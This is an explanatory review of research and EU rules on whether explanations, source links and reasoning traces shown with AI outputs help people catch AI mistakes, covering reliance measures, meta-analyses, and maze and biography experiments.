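# Do explanations, sources and visible reasoning help people catch AI mistakes?

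## What is shown to users, and how is its help measured?

Many AI systems now accompany a credit score, a diagnosis or a chat reply with reasons for it, links to web pages, or a record of the steps that came before it. An explanation is any reason that a system shows a user in support of its output, whether or not it describes how the system produced that output. Researchers test explanations mostly by asking volunteers to make decisions with an AI's advice and varying what appears beside the advice. One group usually sees the advice without an explanation, and researchers compare the other groups with it to measure what the explanation adds.

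### The displays

A feature attribution shows which parts of the input carried the most weight in a prediction. For example, a mail program might highlight the words "prize" and "claim today" in a message it moved to the spam folder. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two ways of computing these weights. Methods such as Grad-CAM compute them from the model's internal workings, while LIME and SHAP build a simpler model from the original's inputs and outputs and take the weights from it. A related display shows examples instead of weights. A bird identification app, for instance, might put earlier photographs of the same species beside the user's own.

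A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, to justify it. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether grapefruit juice is safe with a certain pill, and the chatbot answers no. The person asks why, and it produces a paragraph on how the juice changes the drug's absorption. That paragraph may well be sound, but the model wrote it after the answer was fixed.

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its final answer. If a user asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper over two years, the trace might contain a sum of the monthly fees, then a new sum that includes a set-up charge. Many products instead show a reasoning summary, which shortens the trace to a few lines. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary, while DeepSeek's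 R1 model gives access to the full trace. A trace or summary is faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer, which is a separate question from how much of the trace users see.

Search assistants commonly show source links. For example, one might give a museum's opening hours with a link to the museum's own site. The link lets users check the answer against a source outside the AI, but only if they open it.

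An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites. An agent asked to book a train may first list its plan (compare departures, pick the cheapest, pay) and then log each page it opens and each form it fills in. The user of an agent has to accept or stop an action, sometimes within moments.

### Why developers provide them

Explanations are shown partly to make systems easier to use. Casolin and colleagues describe the purpose of explainable AI as helping people understand a system and predict its behaviour, so that they know when to accept its recommendations. Palod and colleagues describe an older aim of raising users' trust in systems that were reliable but opaque. The two aims conflict when the system is wrong, because a display that raises trust then makes users more likely to accept the mistake.

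Accountability is another reason to explain AI decisions. The European Commission argues on its *AI Act* page that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the decision unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant or someone claiming a public benefit. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers cannot challenge a mistaken refusal if they don't know the reason for it.

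European law has turned this argument into duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts a leading case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every computing step does not satisfy this duty. Changes to EU data protection rules are under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces the position that the Council agreed on 21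 October 2026, which is not yet law.

The AI Act adds a further right. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person adversely affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. But it will have little practical effect until 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules in July.

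The right to an explanation also applies only where no other EU law provides it, so a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc treats it as secondary to the GDPR. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence needed to reconstruct it.

Both of these rights serve the person affected by a decision. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, covers the people who supervise an AI system. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, and override or halt it. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much. This duty also does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. It concerns what people can actually do with a display,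 which only experiments on people can determine.

### Trust and reliance

Trust in an AI is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and point out that a person's trust in a system can be higher or lower than their reliance on it. One person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having examined its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

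Questionnaires are easy to run, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected ratings of trust, usefulness, understanding or confidence. Such ratings can show whether people find a display pleasant to use, but they are a poor guide to whether it helps. Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which participants often called feature-based explanations easier to use and interpret, yet decided more accurately with example-based ones. In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, with 274 participants, explanations that contained examples appeared to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but participants who saw them also relied more on its wrong recommendations.

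### Measures of behaviour

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct answer. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Discrimination is how well a person tells correct answers from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to accept. Someone who accepts every answer never under-relies, but over-relies whenever the AI is wrong and shows no discrimination.

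Several common measures do not capture these distinctions. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments reported decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that were correct. Accuracy alone cannot show whether people judged well or simply followed a good system. Eight experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Both measures leave out whether the AI was right.

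Even the over-reliance rate has a weakness. A person who would have made the same mistake unaided counts as over-relying, although the AI changed nothing. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments used a two-step procedure in at least part of their work: participants decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Comparing the two decisions yields a pair of measures:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person starts wrong, the AI is right and the person ends right, divided by all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right.
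- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person starts right, the AI is wrong and the person stays right, divided by all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong.

Relative AI reliance measures how often people take good AI advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often they resist bad advice. Both run from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and one can change without the other. According to Casolin and colleagues, the researchers who introduced these measures found that feature attributions raised relative AI reliance but made no significant difference to relative self-reliance.

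A less common measure, used in two of the 22 experiments, is the automation bias ratio, which compares odds. It equals [*D*/(*N* − *D*)] ÷ [*B*/(*N* − *B*)], where *D* is the number of times people abandon a right decision for the AI's wrong one, *B* is the number of times they keep a right decision despite the AI's wrong advice, and *N* is the total number of cases. A value above 1 means that, when given wrong advice, people abandoned a right decision more often than they kept it.

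The two-step procedure makes people think the question through before they see the AI's answer. People rarely use chatbots this way, so the results may overstate how well everyday users catch the AI's mistakes.

Researchers need to measure the time and effort it takes to check an AI answer separately from the number of errors caught. They can time each decision or ask users about mental demand, as five of the 22 experiments did. If a display doubles the time each decision takes without changing the number of errors caught, its users are worse off.

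### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. People who see only the answers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They correctly accept 64 answers and correctly reject 12, for a total of 76 correct judgments. A second group also sees an explanation and accepts 90% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. This group correctly accepts 72 answers and correctly rejects 9, for a total of 81.

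The explanation raised accuracy by five judgments in a hundred, but people caught 9 errors instead of 12. They accepted eight more right answers and three more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (eight divided by three), the explanation did net harm.

The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table, the acceptance rates stay fixed and only the number of wrong answers out of 100 changes.

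| Wrong answers in 100 | Correct judgments, bare answer | Correct judgments, with explanation | Errors caught, bare answer | Errors caught, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 87.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 76 | 81 | 12 | 9 |
| 40 | 72 | 72 | 24 | 18 |
| 50 | 70 | 67.5 | 30 | 22.5 |

In every row, people catch a quarter fewer errors with the explanation, but the change in their accuracy ranges from a gain of almost nine points to a loss of two and a half, with no change when 40 answers are wrong. The more accurate the AI is, the more people can improve their accuracy by simply accepting its answers.

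Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate discrimination from the tendency to accept. It supposes that every answer strikes the user as more or less plausible, that right answers seem more plausible on average, and that the user accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. The plausibility of right and of wrong answers then forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is *d′* (say "d-prime"):

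*d′* = *z*(acceptance of right answers) − *z*(acceptance of wrong answers)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is about 0.84 and *z*(40%) is about −0.25. A *d′* of 0 means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, *d′* for the bare answers is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09. With the explanation it is 1.28 − 0.13, or about 1.16 using unrounded *z* values.

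Discrimination has hardly changed, but the threshold, usually measured as minus half the sum of the two *z* values, has dropped from about −0.29 to −0.70. A lower threshold means that the explanation has mostly made people readier to accept.

The rise in *d′* is so small that a different measure, the difference between the two acceptance rates, falls instead, from 40 percentage points to 35. When half the answers are wrong, this difference determines accuracy, so accuracy also falls in the table's last row. A tiny change in *d′* should not carry much weight, because its direction can depend on the assumption about bell curves.

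Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and asked them to judge whether an AI's answers were correct. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The researchers chose this even split because people who trust every answer from a near-perfect AI are right most of the time, which makes all displays seem to work. The split removes that advantage, but it also shows people far more errors than they would meet with a good system on ordinary questions.

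Two of their groups show why the separate rates matter. One read full reasoning traces, and the other read arguments for and against the AI's answer. Both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but the trace readers accepted answers more readily. They accepted 76% of the right answers and, as the accuracy figure implies, about 55% of the wrong ones, while the other group accepted about 68% and 47%. The groups' *d′* values were about 0.58 and 0.54, a difference too small to be meaningful with some 25 people in each group.

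The same experiment also measured "false trust", which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. In the invented example, the over-reliance rate rises from 40% to 55%, and false trust from 11% (8 of 72 accepted answers) to 13% (11 of 83). If half the answers were wrong, the over-reliance rates would stay the same, but false trust would be 33% and 38%.

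A study needs to report how often people accepted right answers, how often they accepted wrong ones, and what share of the answers was wrong, because that share alone can determine whether the overall result is a gain or a loss. Readers can use these figures to estimate the result for a more or less accurate AI, but only roughly, since people may become warier after seeing several errors in a row.

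## On average, do explanations improve on the AI's bare answer?

Explainable AI researchers have hoped that showing a reason beside an answer would help people judge answers case by case. A doctor, for example, would know to discard a diagnosis that rested on a smudge in the corner of a scan. In early experiments, people who had an AI's answers and explanations decided more accurately than people who worked alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in almost every case the AI alone would have scored higher still. In one experiment, volunteers trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with an AI's answers and explanations, while the AI by itself got 87%. People could have made this gain by agreeing with the AI more often, without getting better at judging its individual answers.

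### Showing people the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea that the best explanation is a model simple enough to read. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. The simplest version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it predicted. Both groups were given the same apartments and predicted prices.

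A reader could find that the formula gave bathrooms too much weight, which made it badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they evidently understood it. But in the first experiment, people who could see a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. On ordinary apartments, where following the model was a good idea, people who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of an eight-feature one. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

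In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates, and this time the visible formula did no harm. The fourth experiment dropped the initial estimates, and the formula did harm again, except among participants who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

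The third result raises a problem for much of the later research. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide alone before they saw the AI's advice, and that step may remove a harm that explanations cause in ordinary use.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test that people could not pass by always agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. In the review tasks, bonuses started at 90% accuracy, so workers could not earn one by following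 the AI every time.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, which is slightly more than a bare answer. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words supporting the AI's answer, the words for and against it, or the supporting words with the opposing ones added only when the AI was unsure. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, drawing on a test-preparation book, because highlighting cannot show a chain of logic.

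None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the supporting words got 88%.

Although the totals were similar, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, seeing reasons improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most people could already see those mistakes unaided. These results rest on few items, since the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the logic questions. Participants also found out after each item whether they had been right, which should have made the AI's weaknesses easier to learn. Users of a real system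 seldom get such prompt feedback.

### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting their results to a common scale. The usual scale here is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

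Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine articles with suitable data for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People who had an AI with explanations outscored people who had no AI by 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). They outscored people who had the AI's advice without explanations by 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The second estimate, based on 999 observations, was compatible with a slight harm, no effect or a worthwhile gain.

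Four years later, with much more data available, Haag (2026) combined 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The effect was 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76) compared with no AI, across 4,589 participants, and 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) compared with unexplained AI advice, across 7,706 participants. Both estimates are close to the earlier ones, but the interval for what explanations add is now a third as wide and just excludes zero.

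An effect of 0.09 is very small in practice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about five percentage points, so an explanation with this effect would add less than half a point, or about one more correct judgment in every 220 reviews.

The two meta-analyses also defined explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation. By that definition, the experiments by Bansal and colleagues had no group without explanations, so the meta-analysis could not include them when comparing advice with and without explanations. Haag treated advice with a confidence score as unexplained, which makes it slightly harder for explanations to show a benefit.

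Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag used a checklist from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, to rate each study for weaknesses such as poorly documented random assignment or the removal of participants after assignment. The table gives the effect of adding explanations to AI advice in different groups of studies.

| Studies included | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
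| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only four studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the overall effect of explanations is no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies found larger effects than the doubtful ones, so the benefit of having an AI at all looks more solid than the benefit of explanations.

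The last three rows divide the studies by type of explanation. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if you earned €200 more a month". Only feature attributions have an interval that lies above zero, but this does not show that they work best, because the three intervals overlap widely and Haag found no significant difference between the types (*p* = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from either.

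Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reached a similar result from a broader set of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.62 where the AI explained itself and by 0.65 where it did not. With or without explanations, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide a task between person and machine. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because they mostly compared separate experiments, which differed in much besides the explanation, while Haag compared groups within the same experiment.

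### Behind the averages

An average near zero could mean that explanations never do much, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which would make the average a poor guide to any particular product. Haag's larger collection looks more uniform, because five unusual results out of 68 accounted for most of the variation. Without them, the average was still only 0.10. This suggests that large effects in either direction are uncommon, although removing the most extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike.

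A more serious limitation is that these analyses pool overall accuracy rather than the share of AI errors people caught. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, if people's accuracy rose by one percentage point on the 42 answers the AI got right, that would offset a fall of more than five points on the eight it got wrong. Haag's pooled effect of 0.09 could therefore occur even if over-reliance increased.

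*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, looked for opposing effects of explanations within a single experiment. It gave 200 people an AI's advice on a price classification task and showed some of them which features had driven each recommendation. People who saw these explanations found the system more transparent, which was directly linked to fewer cases of giving up a right judgment for the AI's wrong one. But finding the system transparent was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both of these were linked to more such cases. The experiment varied only the explanations and measured the attitudes, so these links are less certain than the effect of a randomly assigned treatment. Still, they offer a plausible account of how the same explanation can make a person both more critical of the AI's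 advice and more inclined to follow it.

Research on automation bias deals with wrong advice more directly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies from journals, with 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce the bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even reinforce misplaced trust. The review left out conference papers, including the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, so its agreement with them comes from separate evidence. It describes a pattern across studies but does not estimate how many more or fewer errors people catch with explanations.

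Accuracy scores also don't measure how long people take. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, about three in ten of the participants who judged reviews and mentioned using the explanations said the highlights helped them read faster. Faster reading is a benefit, but a reader who skims from one highlight to the next can miss a sentence at the end where the reviewer turns against the book.

The pooled experiments also differ from the way most people now use AI. Haag included only classification tasks, in which each decision was either right or wrong, and 336 of the 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis came from tasks where people chose among options or gave a number. The explanations were mostly highlights, weights or examples attached to a predictive model's output. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute gets several paragraphs that mix the answer with the reasons,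 and the important mistake may be in a single sentence when most of the others are right.

For generative AI, the pooled evidence is more favourable to explanations but harder to interpret. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The improvement over people working alone was larger where the AI explained itself (*p* = 0.002). The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, because they tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Their performance measures included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Because the comparison was with people who had no AI, the result also doesn't show how much the explanation added to the answer alone.

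## When can an explanation reveal a mistake?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations seldom help because most describe how the AI reached its answer, while the user needs to know whether the answer is right. On this view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

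### Checking and solving

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a way out exists, a person must either solve the maze or guess whether the AI is right. If the AI also draws a route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than exploring the dead ends. Many problems are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it is hard to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but anyone can check a finished map for neighbours that do.

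A list of weighted features doesn't give users a way to check a prediction. Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows that age and earlier arrests counted most. The user can't tell from that list whether the prediction is right.

Highlighted text lets users check an AI's answer to some questions but not others. To check where Albert Einstein was born, they need only a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm. But highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't establish that a film review is positive, so the user still has to read the whole review, which is the original task.

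Feature weights can still expose a mistake if they show that the AI relied on an absurd reason, but Fok and Weld think this rarely improves decisions. An AI often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible, such as genuine praise in a negative review. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the user would be wrong to reject its answer. Even a user who correctly rejects an answer has to solve the problem without the AI's help.

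Answers that people can check make even a poor AI useful. For example, a person who labels 80% of pictures correctly could work with an AI that labels only 10% correctly. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those labels and do the rest themselves, and together they get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right. The explanation doesn't have to show how the AI actually reached its answer. A route drawn through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI found the exit in some other way.

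Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce this result without the explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public, and some of those decisions were close. For example, two tests used multiple-choice questions about long texts with explanations in prose, but Fok and Weld counted only the interactive version, which was the one that succeeded, as checkable.

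### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 online workers had to find the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, its route to the exit went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

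In the first experiment, some people saw only the recommended exit and others also saw the route drawn on the maze. Without the route, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, but not in easy or medium ones. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised overall accuracy in the hard mazes.

The second experiment replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right, up". These carry the same information, but the reader has to match every word to a square. People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than with the drawn route, and in a further analysis the directions were no better than an answer alone.

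Another experiment offered people a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, accepting all its answers costs an average of 10 cents a maze with the 50-cent bonus and 0.2 cents with the one-cent bonus. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report these effects as model estimates, which appear from their size to be log-odds. The table converts them to odds ratios. The odds are the chance of accepting a wrong answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. A ratio above 1 means that over-reliance was higher in the condition named first.

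| Mazes | Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Bare answer against drawn route | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | Bare answer against drawn route | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | Bare answer against drawn route | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium | Written directions against drawn route | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard | Written directions against drawn route | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
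| Hard, with bonuses | Bare answer against drawn route | 11.8 | 5.6 to 28.8 |
| Hard | One-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

There is good evidence that a drawn route helps people in hard mazes, since the benefit appeared in two separate groups. The evidence that it helps *more* in hard mazes than in easy ones is weaker, because the interval for easy mazes ranges from a large harm to a large benefit, and the researchers don't report a direct test of the difference.

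A small exploratory experiment made the AI's mistakes even more obvious to one group by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong answer. Real systems could rarely use this design, because a program that can detect when a route crosses a wall could discard the route instead of showing it.

The last experiment measured how much participants would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower amount changed after each choice until the two options seemed equally good to them. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. They gave up the most for the explanations that saved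 them the most effort, though 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

These results may explain the disappointing experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people could judge a beer review about as easily as check the highlights, while the arguments for the logic questions took too much effort to follow. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task.

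Mazes are an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first run two studies with a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the AI highlighted its answer in the passage. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not look large. Many participants without highlights said they had skimmed or searched the text, so the researchers concluded that people could search even five paragraphs so quickly that highlights saved little effort.

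That explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. Unless researchers measure in advance how much effort checking and solving take, the cost-benefit account can fit almost any outcome. The Wikipedia studies also fit poorly with Fok and Weld's view that a highlighted passage makes a factual answer checkable, although two of the successful tests they collected did involve factual questions.

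### When the right answer is unclear

Some decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible, whereas a hard maze takes effort but has one definite solution. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

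The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without the AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

With five options, random guessing gives *a* = 0.2 and a difficulty of 1, while full agreement gives a difficulty of 0. Biographies counted as easy if more than 80% of people agreed, and as hard if fewer than 60% did.

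The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder (*p* = 0.039), and on the hardest ones people accepted slightly more of the AI's wrong answers with highlights than without. The evidence is not strong, because the study used only 14 biographies and the matching pattern in people's accuracy was not statistically significant. With or without highlights, people who saw a wrong AI prediction chose that answer more often than people working without the AI, at every level of difficulty.

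The result for hard biographies fits Fok and Weld's account. If a biography mentions both patients and a university, highlighting those words doesn't show whether the person is a physician or a professor. The result for easy biographies is more puzzling, and Zhang and colleagues did not expect it. They suggest that people who know the answer can use the highlights to verify the AI, but those people could have rejected the prediction from the biography alone. Perhaps seeing the AI's weak reasons made them more willing to trust their own judgment.

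### What people bring to the explanation

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI's predictions. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half sorted biographies by profession. Each person made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with the AI's predictions, ten of which were right. Eight of the predictions came with feature attributions. Each of the other eight came with two similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each case.

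Some people overrode the AI because they already had a strong view. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income because they thought the job pays well. Others disagreed with how much weight the AI gave a particular feature, or noticed signs that it was unreliable on similar cases.

| Percentage of final decisions that were right | Feature attributions | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
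| Income, all cases | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Biographies, all cases | 64.4 | 71.2 |
| Income, AI wrong and person right when alone | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| Biographies, AI wrong and person right when alone | 41.2 | 75.0 |
| Income, AI right and person wrong when alone | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Biographies, AI right and person wrong when alone | 72.2 | 58.3 |

People working alone got 61.1% of the income cases and 60.0% of the biographies right. The examples helped them keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, but made them a little less likely to take good advice.

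The examples worked mainly as a warning. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases and was wrong again about the new one, and people reached the right answer in 20. In another 33 decisions, it had been right about both similar cases but was wrong about the new one, and people got only nine right. So showing people that the AI has failed on similar cases can help them catch a mistake even when they can't check the answer itself. The same display can hide a mistake when the AI's record on those cases is good.

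The feature attributions, shown as colored highlights, tended to draw attention away from the case. One participant would "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the biography. In ten decisions about biographies, participants who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing the highlights. In four of these, they disagreed with the highlights but followed the AI anyway, so finding fault with an explanation doesn't always lead people to reject the answer.

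Chen and colleagues treat these numbers as exploratory. Most of their participants were highly educated and knew machine learning well, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. In the larger experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people who saw examples relied more on wrong recommendations, so the benefit probably depends on what the examples show.

### Suspicious reasons

An explanation can also lead people to reject an answer because the reason looks improper. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 biographies described a professor or a teacher. One group saw only the AI's recommendations. A second group also saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty", and a third saw gender-related words highlighted, such as "husband". The two sets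 of highlights came from different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same recommendation.

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. The extra overrides did not improve accuracy. It was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. People who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%, but the first group was no better at picking out the wrong ones.

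The choice of biographies helps explain this. Twelve of the 14 recommendations followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and half of these were right. A person who distrusted the AI and reversed all twelve would have corrected six mistakes and made six new ones. The gendered words were a good reason to suspect bias, but they didn't show which recommendations were wrong.

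The overrides did change how the mistakes were divided between women and men. Without highlights, people labelled 41.3% of the female professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male ones. With gendered words highlighted, this gap fell from about 19 percentage points to under ten, partly because people wrongly labelled more of the male professors as teachers. Job-related highlights widened the gap. An organisation might value the smaller gap, but it is not evidence that staff have become better at finding errors.

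### Predictions for everyday questions

On both accounts, the value of an explanation depends on the question as well as on the explanation's quality. Some answers in mathematics are quick to check. If an AI factors 8,051 as 83 times 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, while finding those factors by hand takes much longer. If its answer is that 8,053 is prime, no single calculation can confirm it. A long derivation is even harder to check, because the reader may have to follow every line to find one bad step. Both accounts therefore predict that a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help less when following the steps takes about as much work as solving the problem.

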